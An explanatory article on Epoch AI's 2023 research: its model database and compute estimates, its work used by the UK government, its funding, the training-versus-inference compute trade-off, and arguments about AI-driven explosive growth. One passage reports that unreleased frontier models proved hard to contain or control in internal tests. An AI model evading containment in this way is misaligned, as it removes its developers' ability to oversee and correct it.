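# Epoch AI in the second half of 2023: AI-driven economic growth, training and inference compute, and gains after training

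## Epoch's model database and its use by governments in 2023

Epoch AI, or Epoch, is a nonprofit research institute that measures and tries to forecast the development of artificial intelligence (AI). It collects data on the size, cost and performance of AI models, publishes the data for free, and uses it to study how fast the technology is improving and how it might affect the economy. Between July and December 2023, Epoch published a report on trading computation in training for computation in use, a review of the arguments that AI could speed up economic growth tenfold, and, with outside co-authors, a paper on improving trained models without retraining them. In the same period, it expanded its public database of AI models and supplied evidence to governments.

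Epoch AI had seven founders, including Jaime Sevilla, its director, and Tamay Besiroglu, later its associate director. At its launch, it said it aimed to improve forecasts of "transformative" AI, meaning systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* gives April 2022 as the founding date and a staff of 13 in early 2023, equal to nine full-time posts. Another nonprofit, Rethink Priorities, sponsored Epoch and ran much of its administration. Nearly all of Epoch's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on the risks of AI that has since been renamed Coefficient Giving.

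### Why Epoch counts compute

A language model is a very large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it on text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. Training and running the model both consist of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, each called a FLOP (floating-point operation). Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to create a model, and inference compute is the number used to run it afterwards, counted per answer or over all its use.

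GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, gives a sense of scale. It has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training the computer must then work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. So the total is six operations per parameter per token, and aitower's *Compute FLOPs*, a short reference page, gives the sum:

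6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Running GPT-3 after training requires only the forward pass, which takes about 350 billion FLOP per token. At that rate, the model would have to process about 900 billion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on, before inference had used as much compute as training.

Researchers usually compare such numbers in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, so two OOM is a factor of 100. Training compute grew by nearly eight OOM between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and GPT-4 in 2023.

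Epoch is interested in training compute because of scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, data and training compute. By 2023, these formulas had held over many orders of magnitude. In its 2023 essay *A Compute-Based Framework for Thinking About the Future of AI*, Epoch went further and argued that compute is ultimately the most important driver of progress, and that progress would therefore become fairly predictable. Compute is also practical to track because outsiders can often work out how much a developer used, while they have no comparable way to measure the quality of its ideas.

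Compute predicts average performance much better than specific capabilities, though. The UK government's October 2023 discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, warned that nobody could reliably predict which new capabilities a model would gain from more compute and data.

### The database

*Announcing Epoch's newly expanded Parameters, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (Rahman, Sevilla Molina and colleagues, 2023) presented the enlarged database, which grew out of a 2021 dataset, on 25 October. Epoch AI collected or edited data on more than 400 systems for the new version. In the six months before the release, it added 240 language models and 170 estimates of training compute.

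Each model has one row in the database. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* lists the fields: developer, date, task, number of parameters, training data and its size, training compute, type and number of chips, how long and how efficiently the chips ran, cost in dollars, citations, and notes on where the values came from. Contributors had to fill in only the name and date, because developers leave much of the rest unpublished.

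Training compute is a common gap, and Epoch has two main ways to fill it. Epoch AI's *Records*, part of the current documentation, works through both for Llama 2-70B, a model that Meta released in July 2023 with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text. Counting operations gives:

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The other method starts from the hardware. Meta reported 1,720,320 hours of chip time for this model. Each chip can perform about 312 trillion operations per second at its peak, and Epoch assumed that the training run achieved 40% of that. Multiplying the chip time in seconds by this reduced speed gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 8% lower than the first method's estimate. The two estimates are very close, given that training compute varies between models by many orders of magnitude.

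Llama 2 is an easy case because Meta published almost everything Epoch needed. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes what Epoch does when a developer publishes less. Epoch prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at efficiency, typically between 30% and 50% for large runs. The simple formula needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. For GPT-4, Epoch had neither the parameter count nor the data from OpenAI, so it estimated the chips and the training time from secondhand reports.

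Epoch labels its estimates to warn users about this. In 2023 "Confident" meant that Epoch had made no significant assumptions, "Likely" that it had made some but knew most of the key facts, and "Speculative" that it had made several that could be wrong. Epoch has since given the labels 90% confidence intervals of a factor of 3, 10 and about 31 respectively, in either direction. The interval for a speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore runs from roughly 3 × 10²³, about the training compute of GPT-3, to 3 × 10²⁶.

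Epoch's checks on database entries were sensible but fairly light. Outsiders could propose entries through a form, and the database manager, Robi Rahman, reviewed them before they were added. Reviewers looked for missing fields, compared each model with others from the same year, and checked entries from new contributors more thoroughly. Epoch did not expect them to redo all of the work. It also arranged occasional spot checks, let users dispute individual cells, and kept entries marked "Unverified" or "Wrong" out of its main view. The guide does not provide for an outside audit, although anyone willing to spend the time can retrace an estimate from the published notes.

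Epoch gave two different sizes for its database in 2023. It originally announced "over 500 notable" systems, while its *2023 Impact Report* gave "over 800 ML systems". A system was notable if it improved on the best result on a recognised benchmark (a standard test), had more than 1,000 citations, had historical importance or saw significant use. Users could download either the notable systems or the full table, which also included systems that met none of these criteria. So the 500 counts notable systems and the 800 most likely counts all systems, though Epoch did not say this explicitly and some growth late in the year may explain part of the gap. Epoch later edited the announcement to read "over 700 notable", and when it opened a data hub afterwards it counted over 800 notable models, a later total that happens to match the report's figure for ML systems.

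In late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 3,731 models, of which 1,128 were notable and only 1,429 had a figure for training compute. Comparing notable models across years is risky because Epoch AI's *Inclusion* now sets the citation threshold at 5,000 and adds a criterion for expensive training runs. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse before 2010.

### What governments used

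Epoch claims in the opening summary of its 2023 impact report that it "had a direct impact on government policies". The report then describes more modest involvement: Epoch consulted and collaborated with two public bodies, a British government paper discussed its work, and Epoch submitted written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry.

The British paper *Frontier AI* is the best evidence that any government used Epoch's work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) prepared it for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The paper credits Epoch directly for two of the ten figures in its main text: a chart of the exponential growth in training compute for OpenAI's GPT models from 2018 to 2023, and a timeline of notable AI achievements in 2022 and 2023. A third figure, which shows how scores on broad benchmarks rise with training compute, comes from a 2023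 paper by David Owen, a senior researcher whom Epoch hired that year.

At least ten footnotes also refer to work by Epoch or its staff. They support much of the paper's account of why AI had improved so quickly: training compute had grown 55 million-fold in a decade, better algorithms roughly halved the compute needed each year, and training datasets were growing by more than 50% a year. For the claim about algorithms in language models, DSIT relied on an analysis that Epoch had not yet published. The published version estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed every 5 to 14 months, so the government's figure was within the range, towards the slow end. DSIT also cited the paper on improving models without retraining, which was not released until December.

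DSIT seems to have used Epoch's work slightly more than it credited. In a footnote, DSIT projects that compute for a single training run would cost $150 billion after seven more years of growth, starting from a reported $50 million for GPT-4. The footnote gives the growth rate as threefold a year, which would produce about $109 billion. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year, the rate in a report on training costs by Epoch's Ben Cottier, would produce $158 billion. DSIT probably used Cottier's rate and rounded it to threefold in print.

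This evidence shows that officials read Epoch's work and found it useful for describing trends, but not that it affected policy. The UK government said that the paper was not a policy position, and none of the eight outside experts it thanked for reviewing the text came from Epoch. Epoch wrote in its report that it also supported DSIT through "consultations and collaborations", but gave no dates, subjects or results.

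Epoch reported that in 2023 it had supported the work of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, but it named no resulting document.

Epoch reported that it had made a submission to the House of Lords inquiry into large language models. The Communications and Digital Committee asked what Britain needed to do about these models over the next one to three years, and UK Parliament's *Large language models* gives 5 September 2023 as the deadline for evidence. The reference numbers that the UK Parliament lists for written evidence run up to 120. At its four hearings in November, the committee questioned Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and several regulators, among others, but nobody from Epoch. The committee later published a report, and the government responded to it.

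Epoch also analysed President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set reporting requirements for developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The general threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, it was 10²³, about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3. Epoch extended its database to cover biological models and found one protein model above the lower threshold. It also pointed out that the order was unclear about general models that developers later fine-tune (train further) on biological data, and about models trained on a mixture of biological and other data. Regulators had little time to use these findings, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

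Epoch's analysis came after the order, so it cannot have been the source of the biological threshold, and nothing in the public record described here credits Epoch with the general threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Epoch has tracked the models above that threshold, but this does not mean that Epoch set it.

### Funding and independence

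Epoch raised over $7 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $6,922,565 for general support, as part of its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Epoch AI's *Funders* dates that grant to April and lists a smaller one of $188,558 from the same funder in February and $100,000 from the researcher Carl Shulman in March. Open Philanthropy supplied almost 99% of the listed total. It also collaborated on the December paper.

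Epoch recognised this dependence, and its plans for 2024 included finding one or two more funders to secure its independence. It did find others, but the original funder's share has hardly changed. By October 2026 that funder, under its new name, had given about $47.8 million of the roughly $50 million in grants and donations for which Epoch lists an amount. These figures exclude paid work for companies and governments, which has grown to include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DSIT and the EU's AI Office.

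One of those contracts later led to a dispute over Epoch's independence. In late 2024 Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI's o3 model scored just over 25% on it, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known. It also reported that Besiroglu had apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier.

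In its fuller and franker reply, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch also conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the outset in future.

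Epoch says that it does not lobby or make policy recommendations, and that it seeks full editorial control over anything it publishes from a partnership. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. The FrontierMath affair is a reason to check such assurances against the contracts, but it involved a different funder and a different kind of work from the 2023 database. Readers can also inspect the sources and reasoning behind many of the database's estimates.

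## The July report on exchanging training compute for inference compute

A developer can improve a language model's answers by using more compute to train the model or more each time it runs. In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, which Epoch released on 28 July, Villalobos (2023) worked with David Atkinson to estimate how far one kind of compute can replace the other without changing performance. As a rule of thumb, a single technique can save about one order of magnitude of either kind in exchange for an increase of somewhat more than one order of magnitude in the other.

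### How the exchange works

Overtraining starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, give the formula as:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. For a fixed amount of training compute, the loss is lowest at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A developer can instead overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more data until it matches the larger one. Training then takes more compute, but each token the model processes after training takes less, because the model has fewer parameters. Overtraining has a limit, because extra data shrinks only the last term of the formula, not the penalty for having few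 parameters.

Pruning also produces a smaller model. The developer starts with a large model, removes parameters that contribute little, and trains the rest further to recover the lost accuracy.

Tree search comes from game-playing programs. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will probably win. The program uses those estimates to explore possible moves and replies, often thousands of them, before it chooses a move. A program with a weaker network can therefore match one with a stronger network by searching more. As play approaches perfection, the range over which training compute can be exchanged for search suddenly falls to almost nothing.

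With repeated sampling, the model tries the same problem many times and a filter picks the best attempts. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, wrote large numbers of programs for each problem, ran them on the example tests in the question, and submitted a few of those that passed. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a version of AlphaCode with a tenth of the training compute could perform as well with about 28 times as much inference compute.

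The table gives the largest exchange they thought possible for each technique, as reprinted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, a 2024 sequel by Ege Erdil. With overtraining, for example, 1.2 OOM more training compute (a factor of 16) saves 0.7 OOM of inference compute (a factor of 5).

| Technique | Training compute (OOM) | Inference compute (OOM) | Usual practice in 2023 |
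|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | Saved training compute |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | Mixed |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | Saved training compute |
| Repeated sampling, answers costly to check | 1 | 1.45 | Saved inference compute |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 | Saved inference compute |

Easy checking matters so much because a model can produce a right answer long before it can do so reliably. Suppose each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of being right. If the attempts are independent, 5,000 of them have a better than 99% chance of including a right answer. If the answers are formal proofs or programs that can be tested, a computer can check them all and find it. Without such a check, someone still has to pick one answer out of 5,000, and a random pick is no better than a single attempt.

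Later work supports the first part of this argument. In *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, Brown (2025) found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt often rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, over four orders of magnitude. That share is the score with a perfect checker, so it is an upper limit for tasks that lack one. Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to be easy to check, though they named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

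The report also covers chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, but gives no span for it because developers either used it or did not.

The report estimated that combined techniques could save 2 to 3 OOM, much less than the sum of the table's rows, because many of them reduce the same inefficiencies. Overtraining and pruning both remove parameters, for instance, so a model that has undergone one gains less from the other. Overtraining and tree search work differently and combine well. In at least some cases, two techniques together saved as much as the sum of their separate savings, but Villalobos and Atkinson regarded this as unusual and expected a third technique to add little. Tasks whose solutions are easy to check were again the exception, with a possible range of 6 OOM or more.

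### Choosing the balance

How much a developer should spend on training depends on how much people will use the model. The report has an example with 300 million users who each use 1,000 tokens a day. Over a year, that comes to about 110 trillion tokens. A model the size of GPT-3 would need about 3.5 trillion training tokens under the Chinchilla rule, and each costs three times as much to process as a token in use. In FLOP:

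Training: 6 × 175 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

Inference: 2 × 175 billion × 110 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

A year of use therefore takes about ten times as much compute as training, so the developer has good reason to overtrain a smaller model.

Erdil turned this reasoning into a general rule. If one order of magnitude of training compute can be exchanged for one of inference compute without changing performance, an equal split always minimizes the total. For example, a company that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could use 10 on each instead, which would keep performance the same and cut the total from 101 units to 20.

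If β orders of magnitude of extra training compute save α orders of magnitude of inference compute, total compute is lowest when training uses a fraction α/(α + β) of it. Let T be training compute and I be inference compute. A small move along the line of equal performance raises training compute in proportion to βT and lowers inference compute in proportion to αI. Total compute is lowest where these changes cancel, so βT = αI.

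Erdil checked the rule with β = 1, α = 2 and a budget of 300 units. Starting from 150 units each, a shift of 0.1 OOM towards training reduces the total to about 283. Starting from 200 for training and 100 for inference, the split given by the rule, the same shift raises the total to about 315. The exact exchange rate has little effect on the split. One side would take ten times as much compute as the other only if α were ten times β or a tenth of it, and nothing in the table is close to that.

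The rule also determines how far to overtrain in the example with 300 million users. A simplifying assumption is that overtraining exchanges 1.2 OOM of training compute for 0.7 OOM of inference compute at a constant rate. The best plan then roughly triples training compute and halves inference compute, which saves about a quarter of the total. Using the full 1.2 OOM would make the total more than 50% larger than without overtraining, because the extra training would use far more compute than it saved.

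Sardana and colleagues did the calculation with the Chinchilla formula, in which the exchange rate between training and inference compute varies. In their main example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on more data would match that quality with 17% less compute overall, a saving of 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. The 6 billion fewer parameters save about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP in use, so the additional training must use about 0.7 × 10²² FLOP. If the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use, the saving rises to 28%.

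They also trained 47 models, with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters, to find out whether small models keep learning from so much data. The smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, 500 times the usual ratio, and the larger ones were still improving at up to 1,000. But the models improved more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs would predict, so the savings from heavy overtraining are probably somewhat overstated.

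These plans all need a forecast of demand, because the developer has to fix the model's size before anyone uses it. Erdil's model assumes perfect foresight and ignores some differences between training and inference, such as the tighter limits that memory speed may place on inference. Erdil thinks the rule would most likely fail because developers could no longer reduce inference compute by spending more on training. A company might already have reduced the compute needed to run its models as far as it could and still spend most of its compute on inference. Epoch AI has since written that the exchange works only over a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude.

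### Stronger versions for a few users

Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to make their public models cheap to run, because inference takes most of the compute for a widely used model. The same companies could run stronger, more expensive versions for themselves or a few customers. On some tasks, the extra inference might match the effect of two orders of magnitude more training compute, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Villalobos and Atkinson warned that policies aimed at limiting dangerous capabilities should allow for this. Safety tests of only the public version could miss capabilities available to the developer in private.

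The July report was right that extra inference compute could improve performance a lot. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, reports that o1's score on a hard mathematics test rose as OpenAI let it use more compute per question. OpenAI then demonstrated o1's successor, o3, using 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. At its highest compute setting, o3 cost about $3,000 for a single puzzle from the ARC-AGI benchmark, according to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*.

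The report's prediction about who would get access was less accurate. OpenAI put its most inference-heavy version on general sale, at ten times the ordinary price. It also gave its downloadable gpt-oss models low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, so anyone with suitable hardware can choose the high one. Companies have not reserved the strongest settings for internal use, though price still limits how many people use them.

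A large gap between public and private models did appear later, though apparently because of safety concerns rather than the running costs that Villalobos and Atkinson had expected to keep the best systems private. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest could be released safely.

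### Later estimates of the exchange rate

Ord's essay offers a simple formula for comparing models that use different amounts of inference:

effective OOM = OOM of training + 0.7 × OOM of inference

Under this formula, replacing one OOM of training compute takes about 1.4 OOM of inference compute, almost the same as the AlphaCode estimate. Ord based the range behind the formula partly on the July report, so the agreement is not independent evidence. The formula also does not predict where the gains stop, and Ord noted that many techniques plateau, after which more inference does not help.

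Ord's more original contribution was to work out the consequences. If a task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks, so a new model would have less immediate effect on the world. Stolen models would also be worth less, since the thief would still have to pay to run them. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revised version from October, Ord (2025) was a little more cautious, saying the change would only "somewhat" reduce the importance of models that anyone can download.

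Ord also described how a company could use large amounts of inference compute to train better models. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. The program played games against itself using tree search, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. The improved network then guided a new round of search, and the cycle repeated. If this works for language models on a wide range of tasks, a private version that uses a lot of inference compute could be valuable even if no customer pays for it.

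Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the exchange rate on recent models in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a study done during a fellowship with the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The study grouped models by training compute and estimated how many tokens the best in each group needed to score 70% on GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla called this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, in line with the July report.

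The arithmetic is wrong. The second number is about 14.4 times the first, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude. A gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude would have required about 2.8 million tokens.

Tokens are also a poor measure of compute, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledged, because models differ in how much compute they use per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third as many parameters. If that held for these models, the gap in inference compute would be only about 0.7 OOM. It probably does not hold exactly, because developers now overtrain to different degrees and many models use only some of their parameters for each token. The comparison also uses the highest-scoring models in each group, which may differ in age and training methods. The study therefore supports the claim that extra inference can replace some training, but it does not establish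 the rate.

Its other findings are more useful. Scores levelled off as models used more tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. The benefit of extra tokens also varied between tasks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger gpt-oss model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens, while on another benchmark the smaller model gained more. Developers have also clearly taken up overtraining, as parameter counts have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the Chinchilla optimum.

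One objection is that developers do not really face a trade-off, because they can train the strongest model that their largest group of chips allows and decide afterwards how much inference to use for each question. This holds for repeated sampling and reasoning effort, which a company can adjust at any time, but not for overtraining, because the developer must choose the model's size before training and that size affects the price of every later token. A company with a limited budget also has to decide how many chips to set aside for users. The objection still weakens Erdil's rule as a description of how companies plan a single model, since the size of the biggest training runs may depend more on the available hardware than on expected demand.

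### How developers divide their compute now

Erdil predicted that neither training nor inference would take ten times as much compute as the other, and so far that has held for the two companies with the best data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of roughly 60 to 40.

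Both splits are approximate. Epoch inferred Anthropic's inference spending from press reports of its revenue and profit margin. OpenAI's total probably leaves out the computers on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts these at up to about a quarter the size of OpenAI's fleet. Including them at that upper limit would raise the inference share from about 50% to 60%.

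R&D also covers much more than training a finished model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that companies use most of this compute for experiments and other preparatory work. If only the final training run counted as training, inference would use much more compute than training at OpenAI, and probably at Anthropic too. Erdil's rule does not specify how to count the experiments, so the even split at OpenAI supports it less than it first appears to.

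Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them, which gives developers a stronger reason to make their models cheap to run.

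## The September review of whether AI could cause explosive economic growth

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments about whether AI that can do most human work would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as rich economies do now. They thought this was about as likely as not by the end of the century, if such AI arrives. They defined explosive growth as a year in which gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, is at least 30% above its previous maximum, so a rebound from a crash does not count. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years. Epoch released the review in September 2023, and Erdil and Besiroglu revised it in July 2024.

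### The historical argument

The review builds on Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, which also supported the review. Davidson's argument depends on accumulable inputs, which an economy can increase by reinvesting its output. Machinery is accumulable, and for most of history labour was too, because more output fed more people. Those people had more ideas, which raised output again. On the estimates Davidson used, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900.

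From about 1880, people in industrial countries had fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer produced extra workers. Since then, output per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly steady 2% a year. With AI systems that could replace workers, extra output could again produce extra labour, and Davidson expected growth to speed up as it had before. Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at over 10%, based on a chance of over 30% that such AI arrives in time and a chance of over one in three that explosive growth follows.

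Davidson acknowledged that the ancient data are very uncertain. Most research on long-run growth treats the industrial revolution as a structural break rather than part of a smooth acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu relied less on history and more on three calculations.

### Three ways to reach 30%

If AI can do all the work, including research, output depends only on technology and capital, which now includes the AI workers:

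Y = A × K^β

Y is output, A is the level of technology and K is capital. If doubling every factory and its AI workforce doubles output, β equals 1. Technology improves through research:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

I is investment in research, λ measures how much additional research speeds up progress, and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Over time, A rises roughly in proportion to I^(λ/φ), so doubling both capital and research multiplies output by 2^(λ/φ + β). If that exponent exceeds 1, output more than doubles, the economy has proportionally more to reinvest, and growth keeps accelerating.

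Erdil and Besiroglu took λ/φ to be about 0.32, based on a study of American research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. So β only has to exceed 0.68, a threshold which already appeared in the 2023 version. If β is 1, doubling the inputs raises output about 2.5 times.

The estimate already allows for ideas becoming harder to find, but it comes from human research, which has expanded gradually. Epoch AI's summary page *Economic impact of AI* includes a July 2026 analysis by the economist Phil Trammell, in which difficulty dividing up work and recombining the results could slow down millions of virtual researchers. That would mean a lower λ in the review's equation.

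The next calculation assumes no technical progress at all, only cheap AI workers. The economy saves a share s of its output and spends it on machinery and AI workers. Growth exceeds 30% a year if the hardware needed to do one worker's job costs no more than:

s^(10/7) × $150,000

The exponent is 10/7, or 1/0.7, because the model gives labour a weight of 0.7 in production. In the July 2024 version, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the cost by assuming that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that costs about $15,000, so s must be about 0.2, which is normal for a Western country.

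At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a higher estimate from the same source, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to save its entire output. Erdil and Besiroglu accepted that explosive growth looked unlikely in that case at the prices they used. But they expected the cost of computation to keep halving about every 2.5 years, which would cut it to a tenth in a little over eight years.

The $15,000 figure is probably too low for this calculation. It is based on chips that last three years and so lose about a third of their value each year, but the formula uses a depreciation rate far below 30%. With depreciation of about 30%, the required savings rate doubles to 0.4, which Erdil and Besiroglu noted some East Asian countries have reached. Physical work would also require robots. If every AI worker needed a $100,000 industrial robot, the required savings rate would be about 0.83 even without the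 extra depreciation. But many AI workers would not need one, and mass production could make robots much cheaper.

The remaining calculation allows for work that AI cannot do. Suppose people must still do a share f of tasks, while AI does the rest at almost no cost. Output then rises by a factor of:

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one task can replace another. If f is 0.1 and ρ is −1, the elasticity is one half and output rises 100-fold. One factor of ten comes from having unlimited amounts of the automated work, and the other from moving everyone into the remaining tenth of tasks. If the change took about 17 years, growth would average 30% a year over that period, though it could return to normal afterwards.

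This assumes a practically unlimited supply of AI labour. If AI supplied only nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise tenfold at most. The July 2024 version estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could simultaneously run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models, or billions based on efficient open models. Those agents cannot yet do everything a person can, and inference costs still limit how quickly AI could add to the workforce. Erdil and Besiroglu considered this argument the weakest of their three.

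### The nine objections

The July 2024 version gives a verdict on how likely each objection is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Likely to prevent it? | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | Governments would have strong reasons to allow AI |
| Inputs that cannot be accumulated | Unlikely | Land and energy leave room for large increases |
| Slow automation | Unlikely | The transition should take 40 years at most |
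| Alignment failures | Unlikely | They would have to keep AI out of a large share of work |
| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely | More AI workers could raise output without new ideas |
| Growth missing from official statistics | Unlikely | Past GDP estimates show little consistent bias |
| Preference for human-made goods and services | Very unlikely | Growth could be large even if people keep some jobs |
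| No acceleration from earlier technologies | Very unlikely | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physical limits | Very unlikely | The economy is far below them |

Regulation is a serious possibility because large training runs need so many chips that governments could find and restrict them. Erdil and Besiroglu suggested that governments could, for some time, enforce limits on runs above about 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the general threshold in President Biden's order. Governments could also require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or stop developers from training on copyrighted data. But better algorithms would gradually make restrictions on training harder to enforce, and a country that allowed AI could gain enormous wealth and military power.

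The review's main historical example is England, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country, but smugglers defeated the ban. This is good evidence that countries struggle to keep a valuable technology from spreading abroad, but weaker evidence about whether they can limit its use at home. A lasting requirement for human supervision would also increase the share of tasks left to people, which could reduce growth a lot.

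An economy with unlimited workers could still run short of an input it cannot accumulate. Growth rates rose by about 1.5 orders of magnitude from the agricultural era until population growth became a bottleneck. From this one case, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated a 40% chance that a new bottleneck would appear before growth sped up another tenfold.

They lowered that estimate after looking at individual resources. Sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land. Even without using land more efficiently, output could grow nearly 70-fold before running out of habitable land, enough for about 16 years of 30% annual growth. Factories and power stations would be harder to scale up, because the world would have to expand them by about 30% a year. China's economy has grown at about 10% a year for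 long periods and 15% at its peak. Erdil and Besiroglu expected AI to make up the difference by helping to build more factories and power stations, but had no precedent for this.

Automation might also be slow, because some tasks, especially physical ones, could need vastly more training compute than others. A 10,000-fold increase in output would mean average growth of only 12% a year if it took 80 years, but 30% if it took 35. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that 30 to 40 years was the slowest plausible transition. They assumed that AI that can do everything would need at most ten orders of magnitude more training compute than the first AI to noticeably affect economic growth.

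They also expected automating the last tasks to add the most, because it removes the final bottlenecks, so even a slow transition might end in a burst of very fast growth. But Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, the summary released with the first version, listed the possibility that automation takes a century or more among the strongest arguments against explosive growth.

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. If companies cannot trust AI with important decisions, people will have to keep making them. If this left a quarter of tasks to people and the elasticity were one third, output would rise only eightfold, which would take about eight years at 30% annual growth. If automation took longer than that, growth would average less than 30%.

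Erdil and Besiroglu agreed that this combination could plausibly prevent explosive growth, though they considered both numbers pessimistic. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States range from 0.45 to 0.87, but nobody knows whether the same range applies between tasks that AI can and cannot do. When they discussed people's preference for human services, they used the same combination, rounded the result to about tenfold, and said that this increase would be enough for explosive growth if it happened in under a decade. Whether growth is explosive therefore depends heavily on how fast the increase happens, which the formula does not predict.

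In the July 2024 version, Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth this century was "about as likely as not" if AI became capable of nearly all human work. They called probabilities below 20% "unreasonably low" but also warned against high confidence that it would happen. Several of the nine objections depend on the same elasticity and would probably succeed or fail together, so they did not simply add up the risks from each.

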